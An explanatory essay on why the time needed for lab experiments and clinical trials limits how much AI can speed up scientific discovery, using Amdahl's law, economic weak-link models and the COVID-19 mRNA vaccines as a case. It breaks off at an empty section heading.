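# How the time needed for experiments and trials limits faster scientific discovery, with the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines as a case

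## The research feedback loop and the stages of testing a medicine

A researcher forms an idea, designs a test, runs it and uses the result to form a better idea. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made much of the thinking faster, but cells still grow, and patients still fall ill or recover, at the same rate as before. If forming ideas took almost no time, how much sooner would researchers have a tested result?

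The answer matters for forecasts of what AI will do to science, some of which predict a century of progress within a decade. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make such a forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but they expect larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is among the most optimistic writers on AI and medicine, yet he allows in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. The COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus, show how long the gap between design and use can be. Researchers designed one of them in about two days, but most of a year passed before the public could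 receive it.

### One round of research

A research feedback loop is one round of forming an idea, designing a test, running it and learning from the result. Suppose a biologist suspects that a compound stops a line of tumour cells from dividing. She thaws some cells, grows enough to fill a plate of small wells, adds the compound to some wells at several doses, leaves the others untreated, waits, and counts the cells. If the treated cells have stopped dividing, her next idea might be that the compound blocks a particular protein, and she starts a second round to test that.

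Growing the cells takes most of the calendar time in this example. Reading the literature better might have led her to the compound sooner, and software can interpret the counts in moments, but neither makes the cells divide faster. Amodei, who worked as a biologist, notes that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or even weeks, "with no obvious way to speed it up".

Latency is the calendar time from the start of a test to its result, regardless of how many tests run in parallel. With more money, the biologist could fill a hundred plates and test a hundred compounds at once, which would give her more results per week, but she would still wait as long for those results as she would for the result of a single test.

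Serial steps must be done in order because each needs the result of the one before. For example, a researcher who wants to combine her compound with a second drug first needs to know which dose of the compound works. She could instead test the combination at every plausible dose straight away, replacing two serial steps with one large and wasteful one. That is reasonable when it only uses up extra plastic and cells, but much less so when the second experiment is a trial on people, since some of them would receive doses that the first experiment would have ruled out.

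Validation means testing in the real world whether a design works and is safe enough to use. Nathan DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, separates validated knowledge from the "candidate knowledge" that AI can produce easily. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), he imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme picks six to make, but only two fit the measuring instrument's schedule. He accepts that capable AI should also make choosing and checking easier, since both involve reasoning, but argues that reasoning alone cannot supply the result of a measurement that nobody has made. People who agree with this principle can still disagree considerably about how many such measurements a medicine needs.

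In some fields, the whole research loop can run on a computer. One program can check a formal proof as soon as another has written it, so a system can propose and discard enormous numbers of attempts. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A biologist who sees a compound kill tumour cells on a plate learns very little about whether it would reach a tumour inside a person or what it would do to the liver, so even a clear result usually leads to another test.

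As of late 2026, AI systems can supply ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data, according to Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?*. In September Anthropic announced a discovery in molecular biology by a system of 950 AI agents, though MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026) reported doubts about treating AI as the discoverer. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT of 637 scientists. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later work such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey may overrepresent heavy users of AI because it recruited through online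 panels.

### Biological and institutional delay

A medicine passes through the loop many times on its way to patients, and the waiting comes from two sources. Biological delay is the time that cells, bodies and diseases take. For example, an immune response has to form, side effects have to appear, and enough patients have to get better or worse. Institutional delay is the time that organisation and rules take, such as negotiating a contract, waiting for a committee that meets once a month, or queuing for a factory. Biological delay is roughly the waiting that would remain if every signature, payment and delivery were instant. Amodei similarly separates the intrinsic time of an experiment on humans from the bureaucracy around it, which he thinks adds unnecessary delay.

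Institutional delays can be useful, since an ethics committee's review may stop a dangerous trial. Researchers can sometimes shorten a biological wait by measuring something that changes earlier.

### Laboratory work, animal work and permission to begin

*Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes the usual path. Developers first find a target, something in the body whose activity a drug could alter to treat a disease. They screen compounds for "hits" that interact with the target, then refine the hits to improve how the body absorbs and clears them, and check what else they interact with. Researchers then test the best candidate in animals to learn how the drug affects the body, how the body processes it, and whether an effective dose is also safe.

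Better ideas can help a lot in preclinical research, because software can screen compounds and discard poor ones before a chemist makes anything. Chemists still have to make the remaining compounds, and developers then have to wait to see how cells respond and whether toxic effects appear in animals. A harm that builds up over repeated doses will not show after the first one.

In the United States, the developer must then submit an Investigational New Drug application (IND) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medicines. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the application contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed trials, and data from any earlier use in humans. Manufacturing can involve a separate wait, because the developer needs a process that yields the same product every time.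 If living cells make the product, some of that wait is biological, and the rest depends on equipment, staff and quality checks.

The FDA has 30 days to review the application. It can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, for reasons such as unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators, or too little information in the application about the risks. The FDA says holds are rare.

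The 30-day wait is a rule, and there are other institutional delays before and after it. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, the acting director of the agency's centre for biological products, writes that existing guidance was not specific to phase 1 trials. Developers who fear a hold therefore spend time gathering more data than the agency needs. Once the FDA has let a trial go ahead, the trial still needs ethics board approval, contracts with the hospitals or clinics that will run it, sites that are ready, and volunteers. A pilot programme that the FDA (2026) described in September pairs developers with outside research institutions, which advise them while they prepare the application. The pilot can shorten the time to the first human dose, though it doesn't change how the body reacts to that dose.

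### Phases 1 to 3

Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose. It involves roughly 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, although trials of cancer drugs enroll patients with that cancer. Researchers typically give a low dose, watch for side effects, and move to a higher dose if the first proves tolerable. Because they test the doses one after another, they have to wait at each step to see how participants' bodies react.

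Phase 2 trials enroll up to several hundred people who have the disease. The FDA cautions that trials of this size are too small to show whether a drug is beneficial. They add to the safety data, give early signs of whether the drug works and at what dose, and help researchers design the next trial. Researchers have to wait to recruit patients, for the patients to complete treatment, and for follow-up, when the patients are observed after treatment.

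Phase 3 trials test whether a product has its intended effect. Drug trials at this stage usually enrol 300 to 3,000 people, but the COVID-19 vaccine trials enrolled tens of thousands. Researchers randomly assign participants to receive the product or a control, such as a placebo. They then compare the groups on an endpoint, which is the outcome the trial measures, such as infection, fracture or death. Phase 3 also provides most of the safety data, because small or short studies may miss uncommon side effects.

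The wait for outcomes is often the hardest part of a trial to shorten. Researchers testing a drug to prevent fractures, for example, have to wait for participants to break bones. Many such trials are event-driven, which means researchers analyse the results once a set number of outcomes has occurred, whatever the date. Researchers can shorten this wait by enrolling more people, since twice as many participants, at the same rate of illness, will produce the set number of cases in about half the time. But extra participants do not shorten the gap between a first and second dose, or make a side effect that takes a year to develop appear sooner.

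Researchers can also shorten a trial with a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that they use to predict the outcome that matters. For example, they can measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. The trial's value then depends on how well bone density predicts fractures for that drug, which researchers have to establish with slower studies.

The three phases of trials can overlap in practice. Sertkaya and Berger point out that companies often start phase 2 while phase 1 is still running, once the first safety and dosing results are in. They can do this because the information phase 2 needs can arrive before phase 1 formally closes. A company may also have the results it needs for the next phase but still spend time analysing, raising money, and signing up hospitals. This idle time between trials, which the industry calls white space, has institutional causes.

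Some of the delay within a trial also has nothing to do with how slowly a disease progresses. Sertkaya and Berger assess possible reforms that address several such delays. Companies negotiate a contract with each trial site when a standard template might do. They write complicated protocols and then have to amend them. Some check every item of data against the original medical record, although FDA guidance does not require complete checking. Companies may have reasons for each of these practices.

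### Review, approval and emergency authorization

When the trials are complete, the developer applies for permission to sell the product, using a New Drug Application for a conventional drug or a Biologics License Application for a biological product such as a vaccine. The application must show that the product is safe and effective and that the manufacturing process is acceptable, which the FDA confirms by inspecting the plant. The agency may also consult a committee of outside experts. Reading, inspection and correspondence take up the time at this stage. The regulator is not responsible for all of it, because published review times include the time companies spend answering questions and amending their applications.

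Rules also determine how much evidence a developer must collect before applying for approval. Since the 1960s, the FDA's standard had been two large controlled trials. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one would generally be enough, BioPharma Dive reported, though many drugs had already reached the market with a single such trial after Congress changed the law in 1997. Two trials can run at the same time, so dropping one is more certain to save money and reduce the number of volunteers needed than to save time.

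Emergency use authorization lets the FDA allow people to use a product before full approval during a public health emergency. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, there must be no adequate approved alternative, and the known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks. Ordinarily, the evidence need only show that the product "may be effective", which is a lower standard than full approval requires. The FDA added stricter requirements for the COVID-19 vaccines, according to FactCheck.org's *Why were the COVID-19 vaccines authorized on an emergency basis*.

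FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained* lists the requirements for emergency authorization. A manufacturer still needed a phase 3 trial, but could apply based on an interim analysis, which is done before the planned end of the trial once the data have met success criteria set in advance. At least half of the vaccinated participants in phase 3 had to have two months of follow-up after their last dose. The agency also wanted researchers to have monitored well over 3,000 vaccine recipients for serious side effects for at least one month, and it wanted enough manufacturing data to show consistent quality.

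The two-month follow-up requirement involved both kinds of delay. Officials chose how long to watch for harms, and could have chosen a different period, but they had no control over how quickly those harms would appear. The FDA expected manufacturers to continue their trials after authorization and to seek full approval, so the longer follow-up continued while people outside the trials were already receiving the vaccine.

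## How unchanged steps cap the overall speed-up

Speeding up one stage of a project can save at most the time that stage took. For example, designing the first COVID-19 mRNA vaccines instantly would have saved only the few days the design took. Amdahl's law, a formula for this kind of calculation, is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who wrote in 1967 about computers with several processors. Extra processors speed up the parts of a program that can run side by side, but not the parts that have to run in order.

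### Amdahl's law

The law gives the overall speed-up as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project becomes. The term 1 − p is the share of the original time that doesn't change, and p/s is the time the faster part now takes, as a share of the original total.

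Suppose a project takes 100 months, 20 of them spent thinking, and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster. The thinking now takes 0.2 months and everything else still takes 80, so the project takes 80.2 months and is about 1.25 times faster. If thinking had taken 90 of the 100 months, the same AI would cut it to 0.9 months. The project would then take 10.9 months and be about 9 times faster.

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). That limit is 1.25 for the first project, which has almost reached it, and 10 for the second. Making the thinking in the second project 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would raise S only from 9.2 to 9.9. Halving the ten months of other work instead would raise S from 9.2 to about 17.

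Jacky Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calls the law "ultimately just algebra", and people who disagree about AI and science usually disagree about what belongs in p, the part of the work that AI can accelerate, rather than about the algebra. Liang's model leaves decisions that need new human judgement out of p and treats waits such as clinical trials as a further delay. Someone who expects AI to make those judgements would move them into p, but the trials would still be outside it.

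The list of steps is also fixed in the formula. If better thinking makes some tests unnecessary, the unchanged part shrinks too, and a calculation that still includes those tests will understate the speed-up.

### Fewer rounds or faster thinking

A simple model of the research feedback loop allows for this:

total time = rounds × (thinking time + testing time)

A project with six rounds, each taking 6 months of thinking and 12 months of testing, takes 108 months. If thinking were instant, the project would take 72 months. That is 1.5 times faster, the most Amdahl's law allows when thinking takes a third of the time. If better thinking also cut the number of rounds to two, the project would take 24 months and be 4.5 times faster.

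Fewer rounds would help even if thinking got no faster. Avoiding a round saves its full 18 months, including the test, while instant thinking saves only 6 months per round. Four rounds at the old speed take as long as six rounds with instant thinking.

| Rounds | Thinking per round | Testing per round | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 months | 12 months | 108 months | 1 |
| 6 | none | 12 months | 72 months | 1.5 |
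| 4 | 6 months | 12 months | 72 months | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months | 36 months | 3 |
| 2 | none | 12 months | 24 months | 4.5 |

Thinking for longer can therefore be worthwhile. If a full year of thinking before each test cut the number of rounds to three, a team would also finish in 72 months. But a team that tests the first thing a fast AI proposes may need more rounds than before. Nine rounds with instant thinking take 108 months, so the team would save no time.

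At least one round remains however good the ideas are, and in this example that round takes 12 months. Real rounds vary a lot in length, so the time saved depends on which ones better thinking removes. Skipping five experiments on cells might save a few months, while avoiding a single failed phase 3 trial could save years.

According to Alex Oettl's slides *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026), the balance between thinking time and testing time is different when the whole loop can run on a computer, as it nearly can for software. If a test takes a minute, six hundred rounds require only ten hours of testing, and most of the remaining time depends on how fast the thinking is.

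### Latency and throughput

Throughput is the number of results that arrive in a given period. Suppose a funder runs a thousand of the six-round programmes at once, all with instant thinking. It gets a thousand results instead of one, but still waits 72 months for any of them. Liang connects this with Gustafson's law, a 1980s counterpoint to Amdahl's law in which extra processors are used to tackle more problems in the same time. In medicine, throughput is also limited because a thousand trials need a thousand groups of patients.

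There is an exception when many programmes pursue the same goal and some are luckier than others. If each programme has a one in a hundred chance of needing only two rounds, about ten of the thousand will finish in 24 months. Patients who would benefit equally from any of the resulting drugs then get the first one four years earlier, even though no test has become shorter.

Whether a long wait slows science overall depends on whether projects build on one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that fixed lags of a few years between extra AI research effort and technological progress would delay the start of a decade containing a century's progress, but would not prevent it. This is right for projects that do not build on one another. If companies start ten times as many drug programmes each year, and each programme takes ten years, the number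 of results per year stays the same for a decade and then rises tenfold.

The argument is weaker when each discovery needs the one before. A chain of five discoveries, each with a ten-year wait, takes fifty years regardless of how many other chains run in parallel. Liang similarly suggests that Amodei expects AI to compress a century of biology into 5 to 10 years, rather than 5 to 10 months, because some insights have to follow others. Neither argument shows how much of biology has this structure, which is an empirical question.

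### Weak links

Economists study the related problem of how much total output rises when some of the tasks behind it become vastly more productive. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which hypothesis to test. This is a weak link, meaning a necessary task that limits total output however productive the other tasks become.

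The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. More exactly, it is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1 percent. Suppose that research output Y depends on thinking T and experiments E as follows:

Y = (T^ρ + E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

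When σ is below 1, thinking and experiments are complements and ρ is negative. As T grows without limit, T^ρ falls to zero and Y approaches E, its upper limit. With σ = 1/2, for example, ρ is −1, and one unit of each input gives an output of 0.5. If experiments stay at one unit, a hundred units of thinking raise output to 0.99 and infinite thinking raises it to 1, so output can at most double. When σ is 1 or more, unlimited thinking gives unlimited output.

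Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, notes in slightly different terms that Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 1/2. He applies the weak-link model to research. Machines of all kinds account for very roughly a third of research spending, based on American and OECD figures. With σ = 1/2, making all those machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do would make research 2.25 times faster. If AI could do only half of the machines' work, because the rest needs microscopes, centrifuges and buildings, making AI infinitely productive at that half would make research 1.44 times faster.

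The gain becomes much larger when AI takes over tasks that people do now. If an infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of them, the ceiling on the overall speed-up would be 4 times, and if it took over 90 percent, the ceiling would be 225 times. Benjamin Jones concludes that the breadth of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few. He thinks enormous gains are possible in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, but that drug development may speed up only modestly.

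His choice of σ has some support. In an earlier study, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the same parameter across hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about 1/2. But they measured how a team's output varied with the people in it, so applying their estimate to AI is an extrapolation.

These ceilings are also too high for a single project that has to wait for tests, because they assume that savings from the accelerated tasks can be moved to the remaining ones. When one third of the work is accelerated, Amdahl's law gives a ceiling of 1.5, while Benjamin Jones gets 2.25. His laboratory has a fixed budget and can move the money it saves into the remaining tasks, which then get 1.5 times as much funding (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). That money can pay for more technicians, but the months saved on thinking can't make a twelve-month test end sooner.

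### How Jones and Tonetti model future growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) uses weak links to forecast growth for the whole economy. In its model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms automate a task when machines become cheaper. Research produces ideas that improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

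They set σ at 0.3. Most of the estimates they cite for substitution between labour and capital are between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that these are upper limits for σ because they include the effect of firms automating further tasks. They also note that computers' share of income in US private business has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if computing cannot easily replace other inputs.

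When σ is low, even extreme automation raises output only modestly. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that account for a third of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a little under a fifth with σ = 0.3, rise by half with σ = 1/2, and more than triple with σ = 3/4.

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each had been automated in each decade. For US private business, the estimated automated share rose from about 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They then ran two versions of the model forward in time.

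In the first version, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth. This path is almost the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of tasks for good.

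In the second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this is best read as the point where the model breaks down.

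The measurements behind these paths are uncertain. If the true rate of automation was half what the AI tool reported, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and the numbers have already changed. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Pablo Balsinde's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts the gap at 5 percent a year.

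The model also describes a different constraint from the one a clinical trial imposes. Its weak links are tasks that people do, and its equation for ideas turns research spending into new knowledge with no delay. Replacing every laboratory technician with robots would remove some of those weak links, but researchers testing a fracture drug would still have to wait for fractures to occur among the trial's participants.

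### Disputes over automation and substitution

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it should persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. While Jones and Tonetti fit the model to several decades of data, Coey thinks the last three to five years contain important new information. AI might change the parameters, for instance by helping scientists recombine earlier work. He suggests adding a third input to the model, digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. General-purpose robots would have a similar effect on physical work. If they could soon do what people do, human labour would stop being the weak link and the estimates of σ would matter much less.

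Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks at once, whereas real companies have strong incentives to direct innovation at whatever is holding them up. This seems right, and it applies to testing too: as ideas become easier to produce, a faster way to recruit patients becomes more valuable. But companies can probably speed up recruitment and contracting more than they can shorten the time a disease takes to progress. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions to the model is far easier than building them.

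Other critics argue that σ is higher in research than in the rest of the economy. The most detailed version of this argument concerns AI research, where experiments are computations and computing power is scarce. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* starts with the usual estimates of σ. One of these, 0.7, comes from US manufacturing. It implies that unlimited AI researchers with today's computers could make progress in AI software only about 6 times faster, if thinking and computing start out equally important. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 times implausible.

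Davidson thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling on the overall speed-up at 32 times or more. He gives several reasons. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, but automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. These estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because people reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and fit more of them on the same computers as their algorithms become more efficient.

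A commenter on his post questioned whether the formula is suitable at all. For a company with today's computers but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal employee, the same calculation would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed up the work only about fourfold. Yet real AI companies already work far more than four times faster than this hypothetical one. The ceiling depends on what one assumes about the starting point, and nobody has measured this well.

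*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the only direct estimate for AI research, and the result depends on the model used. The baseline model implies that computing power and researchers are strong substitutes. When the calculation allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to zero, so extra thinking alone would achieve very little. Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Davidson's argument is fairly persuasive for software, but it applies to medicine only where researchers can answer the same question with a smaller or earlier test.

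A fast feedback loop could still overcome weak links. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several research sectors and derive a condition for explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising. Two feedback loops raise growth: discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns slow growth because new ideas get harder to find. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

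Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar threshold. If the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth explodes when a measure of total feedback exceeds 1. The measure is 0.95 in the first version of the model and 2.06 in the second, so whether growth explodes depends on how fast they assume machines improve. Even at 2.06, weak links delay the explosion for decades.

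Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the question similarly open for AI research alone. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if the range of research tasks AI can do and the work it gets out of each unit of computing power both grow fast enough. This happened in 49 percent of his simulations. He leaves out the computing power that experiments use, so his model cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration.

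Davidson and colleagues get much faster growth than Jones and Tonetti. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research tasks in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances quickly enough. But the six-round project takes six years even with instant thinking, so growth on that schedule would have to come mostly from research with shorter tests or fewer rounds.

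## Whether better thinking can replace experiments

Better thinking might reduce the time spent on testing, which instant thinking alone would not do. A researcher might need fewer rounds of tests, find a faster test, or learn more from each round by running many tests at once. Disagreements about how much AI will speed up medicine are mostly about how much time these improvements could save.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect AI to become enormously capable and warn that it could kill everyone, accept that experiments will slow it down. But in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they expect experiments to limit AI less than Amdahl's law might suggest, because someone who thinks well enough can often avoid a test or find a quicker one.

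### Whether biology is short of ideas

Amodei asks how much a project gains from more intelligence when everything else stays the same, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

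He thinks biology is different. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and these discoveries are often new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He argues that smarter researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many also seem to have come later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. And because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could work on many at once.

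In terms of the loop model, Amodei claims that better thinking reduces the number of rounds and that many projects can run in parallel. He expects much smaller gains from shortening the tests themselves. He therefore predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, which would require a long series of animal experiments and new instruments to work the first time.

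CRISPR supports only part of this argument. In the 1980s nobody knew what the repeated sequences in bacterial DNA were for. In 2005 researchers searching DNA databases noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched DNA from viruses, and in 2007 others showed experimentally that bacteria use these sequences as an immune system. A cleverer biologist might have found the match sooner, but not before the viruses had been sequenced. The 25 years were spent partly waiting for an idea and partly waiting for data, and Amodei does not estimate the proportions.

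Choosing well what to test can save a lot of time when most hypotheses are useless. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that either pick the most productive hypothesis or pick one at random. An agent that picked the best one 90 percent of the time finished up to 8.9 times faster than an agent that did so 10 percent of the time. But even an agent that always picked the best one needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, or about nine tests. Luuk fixed the length of a test in advance, so the simulation doesn't show whether a smarter agent could find a shorter test.

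### When old data hold the answer

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, thinking can often make a test unnecessary because earlier observations already contain the answer. Their main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They write that the theory was not tested on new data for eight years, until astronomers measured how the sun bent starlight during the eclipse of 1919. In their view, the wait did not hold back science, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not, and careful thinkers could tell from this that it was right.

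The dates support their case less than this suggests. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. The eight years run from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction that starlight would bend by half the amount the finished theory gives. A German expedition set out to measure the bending in 1914, but the First World War stopped it. A good measurement that year would have shown that the 1911 prediction was wrong.

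Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for Einstein's finished theory of general relativity. But Einstein needed no new measurement only because astronomers had spent many decades recording the planet's position. The quicker tests that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest also depend on earlier physical work. A civilisation with satellites could, as they say, check the theory with orbiting clocks in less than a day, but only after building the rockets to launch them.

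Medical researchers have a large stock of old data too, including past trials, patient records and measurements of related compounds. DeBardeleben expects such records to become more valuable, because researchers can use data from one programme to check claims from another. This depends on whether someone recorded the instruments' calibration and the experimental conditions. He thinks a small, well-documented collection can be more useful than a large, poorly documented one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI researchers to reuse old data, but like DeBardeleben, they do not estimate how many experiments this would save.

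When hypotheses are easy to generate, fitting existing data is weaker evidence that one is true. If an AI system proposes a million false hypotheses, and each has a one in a thousand chance of fitting the data by luck, about a thousand will fit. General relativity was unusually safe from this problem because Einstein had no adjustable number with which to make the theory match Mercury's orbit, but a hypothesis about a disease usually has many adjustable parts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that counting only new observations as evidence is a crutch for people who cheat or suffer from hindsight bias. A good reasoner can allow for the adjustable parts when judging old data, but some of the remaining hypotheses will agree about every existing record and disagree only about patients whom nobody has treated yet.

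DeBardeleben's principle that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made applies to those patients. The best objection is that people can often predict a measurement well enough not to need it. Nobody has to drop a newly designed hammer to know that it will fall. In medicine, how far prediction can replace measurement depends largely on how accurately researchers can predict what a new drug will do in a human body.

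### Simulation

Computers already predict some things well enough to replace many experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that determining them experimentally would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years. They expect simulation to replace physical experiments in other fields, including materials science and pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body absorbs and clears drugs. Yudkowsky and Soares point to robots that learn to move using only simulations.

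These successes depended on earlier measurements or well-understood physics. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about fifty years. A simulated robot arm obeys equations of motion that engineers already know. No comparable set of equations describes what an unfamiliar molecule will do to a liver over two years. If a drug attaches to a protein that the programmers left out of a simulation, the simulation will miss any resulting side effect.

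DeBardeleben therefore expects simulation to make good measurements more valuable, since researchers need them to learn where they can trust the simulated results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 paper, likewise says that how much each discipline speeds up will depend on how far its researchers can remove the validation bottleneck.

A simulation that isn't good enough to replace trials could still be very useful. About 10 percent of the drugs that enter human trials succeed (Ruxandra Teslo, *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, 2026). Suppose a simulation accepts 90 percent of the drugs that would succeed and rejects 90 percent of those that would fail. Out of 100 drugs, it would accept 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones. Half of the drugs entering trials would then succeed, so a company would need to test two drugs for each success,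 on average, instead of ten.

This would be a large improvement, but half of the accepted drugs would still fail, so doctors could not safely give them to the public without a trial. For 99 percent of the accepted drugs to be good, the simulator would have to reject 99.9 percent of the bad ones. Researchers would also need a lot of human data to show that it was that accurate.

### Faster and combined tests

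When researchers can't avoid a test, they may be able to get its results sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest finding a quicker test that is equally reliable, running several experiments at once and separating the results afterwards, or building faster equipment. For example, instead of ordering many drugs separately from a laboratory, a researcher might order one bacterium with the genes to make them all. People already adapt like this when tests are expensive. Software engineers try things constantly and fix what breaks, but the builders of a space probe check it at length and fit as many experiments as possible on board.

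Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project, which sequenced most of human DNA, as an example of clever people removing bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the work in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. Finishing in thirteen years instead of fifteen is only about 1.15 times faster, but this understates the gain because the planners had already assumed that sequencing would become cheaper. The project is good evidence that better equipment can greatly speed up a slow measurement. It is much weaker evidence about trials, because laboratories can sequence many pieces of a genome at once, but a patient's two years of follow-up cannot be divided in the same way.

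They also suggest replacing one slow, reliable test with many fast, less reliable ones. If a test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, the majority verdict of eleven such tests is right about 92 percent of the time, as long as their errors are independent. But if all eleven use mice, and mice process the drug differently from people, the tests will tend to be wrong together and the extra ones will add little. DeBardeleben has a similar worry about research programmes in which every project looks plausible but all rest on the same mistaken assumption. He suggests that facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the assumption wrong.

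There is little evidence yet on how well AI can invent new kinds of tests. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), researchers have paid relatively little attention to this problem. Existing systems choose among experiments that people have already defined. Eve, an early robot scientist, could select compounds and test conditions, but its designers had decided what it could do and measure. Software can reject a plan with an impossible schedule or an unsafe step before anyone runs it. This avoids some wasted rounds, although a plan that passes may still fail as an experiment.

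Faster tests in medicine often rely on surrogate endpoints. Amodei suggests that ageing research may most need reliable biological markers of ageing, so that researchers do not have to wait decades to see whether a treatment extends life. Teslo agrees that AI could help find such markers. To check from old trials that a marker predicts longer life, researchers would need long trials of drugs that changed the marker. Those trials do not exist, because nobody has yet shown that any drug slows human ageing.

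### Better drugs and shorter trials

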